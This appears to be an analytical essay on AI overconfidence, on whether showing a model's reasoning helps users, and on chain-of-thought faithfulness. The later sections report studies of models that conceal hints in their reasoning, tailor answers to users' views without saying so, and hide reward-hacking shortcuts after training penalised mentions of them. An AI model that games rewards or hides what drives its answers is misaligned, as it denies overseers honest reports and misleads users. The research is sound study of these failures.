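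People may also expect too much of an AI whose quality they don't know. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts of a 1950s game show and decided which of three contestants was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When participants didn't know its accuracy, the worst AI made them less accurate than they had been on their own. Telling them its accuracy prevented this. The best AI helped them equally whether or not they knew its accuracy, because they already expected it to be good. When people expect this much, disclosing accuracy hurts the developer of a poor AI without doing much for the developer of a good one.

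### Does a model know when it is wrong?

Davies's expert either has no private knowledge of his competence or knows it exactly. Current AI models are somewhere in between. They tend to be too confident, but can often tell which of their answers are more likely to be right.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. For the 87 suitable problems, its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). For a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, there was a 71% chance that the model had given the solved one the higher estimate. It solved 24% of the problems to which it gave a chance of 75% or more, and 7% of the rest.

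Those numbers probably exaggerate the model's usual overconfidence, because Khaitan and colleagues included only problems on which the model had predicted it would do well, and such a selection will include many on which it overestimated its chances. Other studies find the same tendency without that selection. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that every model tested was overconfident about command-line tasks, by between 13 and 41 percentage points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some AI agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at 22% of tasks. Asking an agent to look for bugs in its work gave the most realistic estimates.

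Even a very capable model may express almost the same confidence in everything. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90 out of 100. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98, but only 81–83% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence ratings more widely.

Some models do better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where right counts as 1 and wrong as 0, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.188 they would have got by guessing and stating a confidence of 25%. The comparison with people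 is weak because it rests on one volunteer, who had a minute per question. The score also depends on accuracy, not just on how realistic the stated confidence is.

Experience of failure helps some models more than others. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, while GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were inaccurate.

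A model may contain information about its errors that it doesn't use when asked how sure it is. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) describes a small added component that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) reviews evidence that such information can affect what a model does without being available to its self-assessment. But in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), two models trained to predict their own and each other's correctness showed no advantage in predicting their own. An outside judge with the same training may therefore be able to assess an answer's reliability as well as the model can report it.

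Overconfidence can make an adviser more willing to justify an answer rather than give it bare. The doctor in the earlier example has an income of 100 times the square root of his reputation, and his patient thinks he is as likely to be competent as not. If he agrees with her, he expects stating his condition to reduce his income by 2.3. If he thinks he has an 80% chance of being competent, he expects the condition to prove right 82% of the time and stating it to raise his income by 2.4. Once he puts his chance of being competent above about 65%, reputation no longer gives him a reason to withhold the condition.

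An overconfident model might show its reasoning freely even if it had a reputation to protect. Its developer, which can measure the real error rate, might not want that reasoning shown. Because the model can partly predict which of its answers are right, the developer could also show reasons only for those likely to be right. Users who noticed would learn to trust answers without reasons less.

### Would an indifferent model solve the problem?

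A developer could try to make a model indifferent to what users think of it by rewarding only correct answers. Such a model would resemble an expert whose ψ is flat and who therefore states the condition whenever it helps the client. This training is easiest in programming and mathematics, where software can check the work, but even there a check can be too weak. Wen and colleagues' programming models, for example, earned their reward by passing only the two simplest tests for each problem. Most medical and legal advice can't be checked automatically, so people have to judge the answers, and they may again reward the ones that look right.

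Shapira and colleagues derive a more limited fix for sycophancy, which subtracts just enough reward from agreeing with the user to keep training from making agreement more frequent. In the example where agreeing scored one point higher than correcting the user, the penalty would be one point, and the assistant would still agree 20% of the time. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and it doesn't remove any sycophancy the model already had.

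Neither approach changes the developer's own payoff. The developer decides whether users see a reasoning trace, a summary or nothing, and can instruct even an indifferent model to keep its answers short. It also decides which model to release. Suppose it trains four versions without using approval, and each independently has a 50% chance of tending to leave out its doubts. If users prefer the versions that do, and the developer releases the one they like best, the chance that it releases one of these is 15 in 16. Approval then influences the product through the choice of model, even though it played no part in training.

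If the developer too were indifferent to its reputation, it would have less reason to fix the mistakes that lose it users. Independent testers could preserve that motive while weakening the developer's motive for secrecy. If they published error rates for the tasks people actually bring to the assistant, the developer would gain little by hiding what its users already knew.

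## Does seeing an AI's reasoning help users tell right answers from wrong ones?

In the economic models, clients draw the right conclusions from an expert's reasons, so explaining his advice can raise or lower his reputation but doesn't improve it on average. Users of AI assistants may react differently, and several recent experiments have studied how they respond.

Seeing an AI's reasoning could make a user more trusting, more discerning, or both. Suppose the AI is right half the time, and a user who sees only its answers accepts 60% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. If seeing its reasoning leads her to accept 75% of each, she trusts the AI more but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If she instead accepts 75% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, she still accepts 60% overall but can partly tell them apart. Discrimination is the gap between the two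 acceptance rates, so it is zero when she accepts 75% of each and 30 percentage points when she accepts 75% and 45%. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and so is following the AI when she knows better.

### More trusting or more discerning?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge whether an AI's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems were right. The problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and were chosen so that participants could follow them but probably not solve them. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people each saw the answers in a different form: alone, with the reasoning trace of the model DeepSeek R1, with a summary of that trace, with an after-the-fact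 explanation arguing for the answer, or with one arguing both for and against it. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Reasoning summary | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
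| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People who saw the AI's reasoning trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. Their discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was more than three times that of people who saw only the answer, and about the same as that of people who saw arguments on both sides.

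This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which calls traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative" and says only the two-sided arguments improved people's judgement. In the paper's results, people judged 60.4% of answers correctly whether they saw the trace or arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues also write that traces increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but in their table that share fell from 47.3% with the answer alone to 41.9% with the trace.

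The trace did not help people reject wrong answers, which they accepted 54% of the time with or without it. Showing arguments on both sides lowered that rate to 46.9%, which is an advantage when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

The sample is too small to settle any of this, because each group made only about 200 judgements. If those judgements were independent, chance alone would produce differences as large as the trace's effect on acceptance, or on discrimination, roughly one time in seven or eight. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

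Readers accepted 86.7% of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and 35.6% when they said it hadn't. But the paper's figures imply that the AI was right in about 55% of the "helpful" cases and 44% of the others. Acting on such a small difference can be reasonable for someone who has to answer yes or no, but it could mislead her if a developer finds a way to make every trace seem helpful.

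*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 308 people each saw a fictional AI's answers to eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so the AI's wrong answers tended to be more plausible than its right ones.

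| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.7% | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 80.5% | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 70.8% | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 78.4% | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report a significant difference of this kind only for sources. People who saw explanations without sources rated the quality of the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for each answer, so it wrote the explanations after the fact. That may be why they were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones than DeepSeek's traces seem to have been.

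Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for example, gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not the stated two-thirds.

AI models that grade other models' answers show a similar weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 of them and found that plausible explanations made them less likely to reject an answer, whether it was right or wrong. On average, the explanations did not clearly change the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

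### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

A user may have relevant information that the AI lacks, and the reasoning could help her see what the AI didn't take into account. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, with 752 people who played hiring managers. For each of 40 invented candidates, participants decided whether to hire, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini model, and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

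For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had the ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating. One group saw no reasoning, one saw a single line, and one saw three lines that led to the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
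|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI when people knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra knowledge | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

When people had the same information as the AI, it was more accurate than they were, so following it more often made sense. When they also had the extra rating, they were more accurate than the AI, but those who saw its reasoning still followed it about four points more often than those who didn't. People had already decided once on their own, so they weren't using the AI to avoid thinking. The length of the reasoning made little difference.

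The smaller gain among people who saw reasoning doesn't prove that they ended up less accurate. Chen and colleagues measure the gain from each group's accuracy in the first half, which reasoning had modestly improved, and a group that starts higher has less room to improve. The higher agreement in the second half is more direct evidence that people who saw reasoning gave their own knowledge too little weight.

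The result weakens the case that showing reasoning helps users correct an AI. These users knew exactly what the AI was missing, so they could have recognized that its reasoning left out the most important fact. In real use, people often won't know what the AI has overlooked, and a trace listing what it considered might show them. The experiment couldn't test that benefit because the researchers had already told users what was missing.

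### More trust without better results

Summaries of an AI's reasoning can raise trust without improving the user's work. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to solve ten logic problems like those in the American law-school admission test (LSAT). Participants could ask an AI assistant as many questions as they liked, and the assistant was right on five of the ten problems. One group saw only its answers, one also saw a summary of its reasoning, and one saw the full reasoning trace.

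| | Answer alone | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of ten | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is fair because both groups used GPT-5. People who saw summaries trusted the assistant significantly more and enjoyed using it more, but they solved no more problems than people who saw only answers. With nearly 190 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a sizeable benefit.

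People who saw the full trace fell behind by 0.7 of a problem, but any of several other differences between the groups could explain this. GPT-5's full trace isn't available, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the smaller model's explanations may still have been less clear. People in this group also had to press a button to see the model's answer, and could decide without it.

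All three groups greatly overestimated their scores. Their confidence was only about five to seven points out of 100 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and seeing the reasoning didn't significantly change that gap. The more people enjoyed using the assistant, the more they overestimated their scores. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that users take a smooth, pleasant exchange as a sign that they are doing well.

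*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that explanations appeared to make people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the prediction already followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy when its explanations were persuasive.

A feeling of understanding may be part of the reason. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. An AI advised them, and half of them also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced its estimate. People who found the AI more transparent were more likely to let it correct their mistakes, but also more likely to abandon a right judgement for its wrong one. They tended to think it more competent and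 to hold it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with following its mistakes. These are correlations, so people may have found the AI transparent because they trusted it.

### Do readers notice bad reasoning?

People could follow wrong answers because they don't notice flaws in the reasoning, or because they notice and don't care. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied this by planting errors in explanations. Each of 800 people read one explanation of an AI's moral verdict on a situation shown in a picture and a short text. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a key step, contradicted themselves, or invented a detail. Readers said whether the reasoning contained an error and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

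| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Leaves out a key step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invents a detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers noticed about two-thirds of the contradictions and fabrications in the reasoning, and on average they trusted the system much less after reading them. Being asked whether there was an error may have helped them, and ordinary users aren't asked. Confident wording, such as "without doubt", made readers less likely to report an error but didn't change their trust.

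Readers were much worse at noticing omitted steps. Most overlooked them, and the omissions reduced trust in the system only slightly. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that AI models produced without any tampering. An omission therefore seems to protect an AI much as it protects Davies's expert, because even a long argument can leave out the step that would have exposed the AI.

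An AI's stated confidence can affect whether people adopt its answers more than the soundness of its reasoning does. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people an AI's answers to six factual questions, half with sound reasoning and half with a planted flaw. People adopted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning, a difference of eight percentage points. The reasoning sometimes ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. People adopted 96% of answers after a confident sentence and 84% after a doubtful one, a difference of 12 points. The researchers had added these sentences to sound and flawed reasoning equally often, so the sentences didn't indicate which reasoning was sound.

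Participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment weren't necessarily wrong to adopt an answer despite flawed reasoning. In the published example, the AI correctly says that Miami isn't on the West Coast, but one step of its reasoning places the city in California. No group saw answers alone, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the reasoning raised trust. Participants did treat a claim of confidence as evidence, even though such a claim is easy to make. Whether they saw the reasoning at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

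### Why trust should not have risen

Under Bayes' rule, a user's average belief stays the same only if her starting belief is accurate. A user who trusts an AI too much is like the patient of the doctor who knew he was incompetent, and her belief should fall. Let p be her initial belief that an answer is right, and q the share of answers that really are right. Let d be how much higher her belief ends up, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. If she interprets the reasoning correctly, it changes her average belief by

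(q − p) × d.

If p equals q, the average doesn't change. If p is greater than q, the average should fall, or stay the same if she learns nothing from the reasoning.

In several experiments, people already trusted the AI too much, and seeing its reasoning made them trust it more. Kim and colleagues' participants accepted 72.7% of answers without explanations and 80.5% of answers with them, though the AI was right only half the time. Fernandes and colleagues' participants read either the AI's reasoning trace or a summary of it, and rated their confidence in its answers at 77 or 78 out of 100, though it was right on only half the problems. The researchers didn't ask the group that saw no reasoning for this rating, but that group reported less general trust in the AI.

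But acceptance is an imperfect measure of belief. Suppose a user rejects every answer because she thinks each has a 45% chance of being right. If seeing the reasoning lowers her estimate to 30% for half the answers and raises it to 60% for the other half, she will accept half of them, even though her average estimate hasn't changed. Some of the increase in acceptance could come from users like her. Trust ratings avoid this problem, but nobody knows exactly what probability a rating of 3.8 out of 5 represents.

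A third kind of evidence comes from testing the same people before and after they see an explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence in their choices hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. That rise would make sense if the explanation had helped them choose better, but their accuracy did not improve.

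Users may apply Bayes' rule correctly but badly underestimate how often wrong answers come with convincing reasoning. Suppose an AI is right half the time, and its reasoning is convincing for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Two users start out 70% sure of each answer, and both apply Bayes' rule correctly when they see the reasoning. The user who knows both rates ends up 69.6% sure on average. The other knows the first rate but thinks that only 30% of wrong answers come with convincing reasoning, and she ends up 78% sure on average.

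Her mistake is understandable, because people usually need some knowledge to produce a fluent and detailed argument, while a language model can produce one for almost any answer. The experiments also make the problem worse than it would be in ordinary use, because researchers select questions the AI often gets wrong. A user who has found her assistant right nine times in ten has good reason to expect the same in a laboratory. But that only explains why her trust starts too high, since the reasoning would still lower it if she knew how to read it.

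### The incentive to persuade

An adviser has less reason to hide an explanation if it can raise trust on average. The doctor whose income was 100 times the square root of his reputation earned 70.7 by giving a bare answer and 68.4 on average by stating his condition. Suppose that hearing a condition also makes the patient more confident in him than the evidence warrants, whether or not the treatment works. If that adds three percentage points to her belief in his competence, he no longer loses income by stating the condition. If it adds five, he earns 72.2 on average. This extension of Davies's model is not in the paper.

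The doctor could do even better by giving an explanation that sounded just as impressive but that no outcome could count against. He would then keep the five-point increase without risk, and his payoff would be 74.2. He prefers empty reasons to useful ones because of the same concave payoff that made him prefer silence. Davies's client would recognize that the reasons were empty, because she can check how predictive a condition would be if the expert were competent, but many users of AI assistants can't check this.

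A developer that profits from trust may show too much persuasive reasoning. Park and colleagues' readers lost trust when they saw contradictions and inventions, so a polished summary is safer for the developer than a raw trace in which the model changes its mind. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, summaries increased trust but neither helped nor hurt performance on the problems, so a developer would have good reason to show them even though they didn't help users find the answers.

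A developer could increase overreliance without meaning to mislead anyone, by choosing the kind of explanation that users say is most helpful. Palod and colleagues' participants found the one-sided argument helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for arguments on both sides and 56.5% for the trace. Of the four kinds of explanation tested, the one-sided argument also led them to accept the most wrong answers.

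Two other experiments found that people's preferences are a poor guide to which reasoning helps them judge an AI's answers. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a version about three times as long, divided into labelled, self-contained steps. The 80 participants rated the labelled version as more useful and easier to use, but they judged 62% of the AI's answers correctly with it and 68% with the ordinary version, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

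*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. With the most popular format, which stated a plan and then carried it out, people found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and reported errors in 19.2% of sound reasoning. With plain step-by-step reasoning, which was slightly less popular, they found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported errors in 7.7% of sound reasoning. The sample was small, but the difference in finding errors was large.

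None of these experiments observed what developers do, so the reversed incentive remains a prediction. The incentive also depends on how long the extra trust lasts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI arguments could be very persuasive even when they supported false answers to scientific questions, but that they persuaded people less after feedback revealed the AI's past errors.

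### Formats that make users more discerning

The strongest evidence that an AI's reasoning can help users, and not merely persuade them, comes from Cohen and colleagues' experiment with LSAT logic questions. It had 80 participants in four groups of 20, and the AI got 60% of the questions right. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right. Those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%, well above both the AI's own score and the 55.5% of people who read explanations written by experts.

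The explanations helped people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People followed 89.2% of the AI's right answers, up from 62.5%, and when it was wrong they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%. A logic question contains everything needed to solve it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Written explanations of visual puzzles are harder to check. When Cohen and colleagues tried several kinds of support on 100 people solving such puzzles, no explanation did significantly better than the AI's answer alone.

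Cohen and colleagues' LSAT result conflicts with that of Fernandes and colleagues, who used the same kind of question and groups about nine times as large, and found no benefit from summaries. One possible reason is that Cohen and colleagues showed an explanation of the answer, while Fernandes and colleagues showed a summary of the model's reasoning, which may have left out the steps a reader would need to check. Another is that an explanation had more room to help in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, where people who saw only answers did worse than the AI because they rejected over a third of its right answers. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only answers already did better than the AI. Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group, so the size of the effect is uncertain and the experiment needs repeating.

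Sources help because they let the user look beyond the AI's argument. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0 points. Most participants, 189 out of 308, never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, participants got 37.0% of questions right if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't, though this may be because more careful people clicked more often. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which users can't take for granted outside the experiment. Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers most of the way back up, from 68.2% to 76.9%.

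An AI that has to argue both for and against its own answer may reveal a weakness that a one-sided explanation would hide. Palod and colleagues' results suggest this, but they come from only 25 people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested a related idea on claims about COVID-19. Some people read a debate between two AIs, and others took advice from one AI that argued for a single side. Debate led to more accurate judgements overall, while one-sided advice tended to raise people's confidence whether or not they were right. Among people who doubted the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with one-sided advice. The final difference of 4.7 percentage points wasn't statistically significant, and the groups already differed by 2.7 points at the start.

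A developer looking for such formats would have to test them on people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate didn't significantly improve the accuracy of any open-source model acting as a judge, so weaker models are poor stand-ins for users.

The formats that make users more discerning do little to increase their overall trust. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study accepted 57.3% of answers when shown arguments on both sides, the same share as with no explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources lowered overall agreement from 72.7% to 70.8%. The economic models assume similar reactions, in which opinions spread out while their average hardly changes or, where trust was too high, falls a little. A developer with an established reputation still has the motive Davies describes for leaving out sources and two-sided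 arguments.

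## Can a user treat the displayed reasoning as a check?

Before she acts, Davies's client can check how predictive the expert's condition would be if he were competent, but not whether it predicts anything. The closest a user of an AI assistant can come to this check is to read the displayed reasoning and judge whether the answer follows from the premises. If the assistant recommends a drug because a blood test identifies the patients the drug helps, the user can see that the argument makes sense, but not whether the test works.

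An AI's reasoning trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may leave out what actually decided the answer. The expert's condition doesn't raise this problem, because it is part of his advice and the client acts on exactly what he told her. So a user might ask whether the reasoning produced the answer, which is the question of faithfulness, or whether it supports the answer, whatever produced it. A student who copies the right answer and then works out a valid proof has supported the answer, but his teacher can learn little from the proof about how he will do in the next exam.

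### Planting a reason and looking for it

Researchers can't directly observe why a model gave an answer, so they give it a reason to choose a particular one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The six kinds of hint, which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and reuses, included a professor's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer, an answer key in the question's metadata, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and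 DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. For potentially harmful hints, the rates were 20% and 29%. Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens (words or parts of words) when it left the hint out and 1,439 when it disclosed it, so greater length did not indicate greater candour. Anthropic also tested models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their answers were scored, and they disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases.

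Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and an AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice the rate Anthropic found for it. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. These percentages therefore depend heavily on the test, and none of them measures how often ordinary reasoning is unfaithful.

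The definition of acknowledgement matters most when the hint is the professor's opinion. A method that first searched for telltale phrases counted 97.3% of the reasoning as acknowledging the hint, while the AI judge, which checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, counted only 53.9%. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for the same answer on other grounds could pass the search and fail the judge. A user reading it would know about the professor's opinion but might still think the other grounds had determined the answer.

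Users who read only the final answer learn even less. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Keyword counts are crude, and a short answer has less room for such details, but an explanation in the answer is no substitute for the trace.

Undisclosed help makes a model's competence especially hard to judge. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with hints. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A user who saw only the reasoning would think the model had solved puzzles unaided when hints had helped it.

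### Influences from outside the question

Assistants now also read emails, notes and web pages, so something outside the user's question may sway the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received a cue to the user's leanings, either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model could infer them. The cue came either in the user's message or through a tool, as if the assistant had looked it up.

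Depending on the type of cue, between 43% and 58% of answers took the user's side. Gema and colleagues looked in the reasoning for a statement that the model was tailoring its answer. In every model, such statements were most common when a plain summary came in the user's message and least common when raw material came through a tool. Overall, the share of answers that took the user's side without such a statement was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. Like Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert, these models were telling users what the users already believed, and the reasoning often didn't reveal it.

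Gema and colleagues also asked another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to spot the tailored answers. When it could read the question, the cue, the reasoning and the answer, it rated a tailored case above an untailored one about 71–73% of the time. Without the reasoning, it did only one or two points worse for cues in the user's message, and not detectably worse for cues from a tool. The weaker GPT-4o-mini did two to three points better with the reasoning than without it. So even for a reader who knew what to look for, the reasoning added little to what the rest of the exchange already showed.

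Instructing models to attribute all relevant information to its source didn't reliably make them more open. The instruction narrowed the gap between tool and message cues in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, unacknowledged tailoring to cues in the user's message became more common.

A trace can also continue after the model has settled on its answer. Researchers who examined models' internal activity found that some models fix their answers early and then generate reasoning for show, which *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) calls *Reasoning Theater*. Such a trace explains the answer after the fact, though it looks like work in progress.

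### What happens when reasoning has to look good

A developer might try to improve a model's reasoning by rewarding traces that look competent or penalising those that look bad. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that Google did the latter by accident, when a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts also applied to what it wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut here means getting the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

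Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

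If shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, yet someone who searched the traces for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. But this was one small run of a model that Google didn't release.

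The same thing could happen to signs of incompetence. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its traces contain doubts about 8 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Answers with no expressed doubt are then right 90% of the time (72 out of 80), and the others 40% of the time. Now suppose raters prefer confident reasoning, and training removes three-quarters of the doubts without changing any answers, leaving doubts about 2 right answers and 3 wrong ones. The reasoning looks more competent, but answers with no expressed doubt are now right only 82% of the time (78 out of 95), and the user is warned about 3 of the 20 mistakes instead of 12.

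A developer can avoid this particular pressure by leaving the trace out of the reward. That is harder once users see the trace, because their ratings of an answer may depend partly on how good the reasoning looks. Training on those ratings can gradually make the trace less useful to users.

Leaving the reasoning unjudged doesn't guarantee that it's faithful either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports training runs that used a common type of penalty for straying far from the text a model would have written before training. In these runs, models learned to cheat while their reasoning described actually solving the problem. One possible explanation is that the models would have described an honest attempt before training, so they incurred no penalty for continuing to do so.

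### Checking the answer, wherever it came from

Even if users can't tell whether the reasoning is faithful, they may be able to check whether it supports the answer. How much work this takes depends on the kind of justification.

The extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at a line per second without a break would take more than six months. But *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) records that Lean's community ran several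 independent checks and certified the proof the next day. Outside computer checks, reported in Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), also confirmed it. Mathematicians had to make sure that the formal statement matched the conjecture and that the checking software worked. They didn't have to trust Claude or Alpöge, or know whether the proof resembled the reasoning by which Claude found it.

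Most justifications leave more to trust.

| Justification | What the user can check | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Every step, by computer | The formal statement may not match her question |
| Quotation with its source | Whether the source contains those words | The source, its context, or the choice of source |
| Calculation | The arithmetic | The formula or the numbers put into it |
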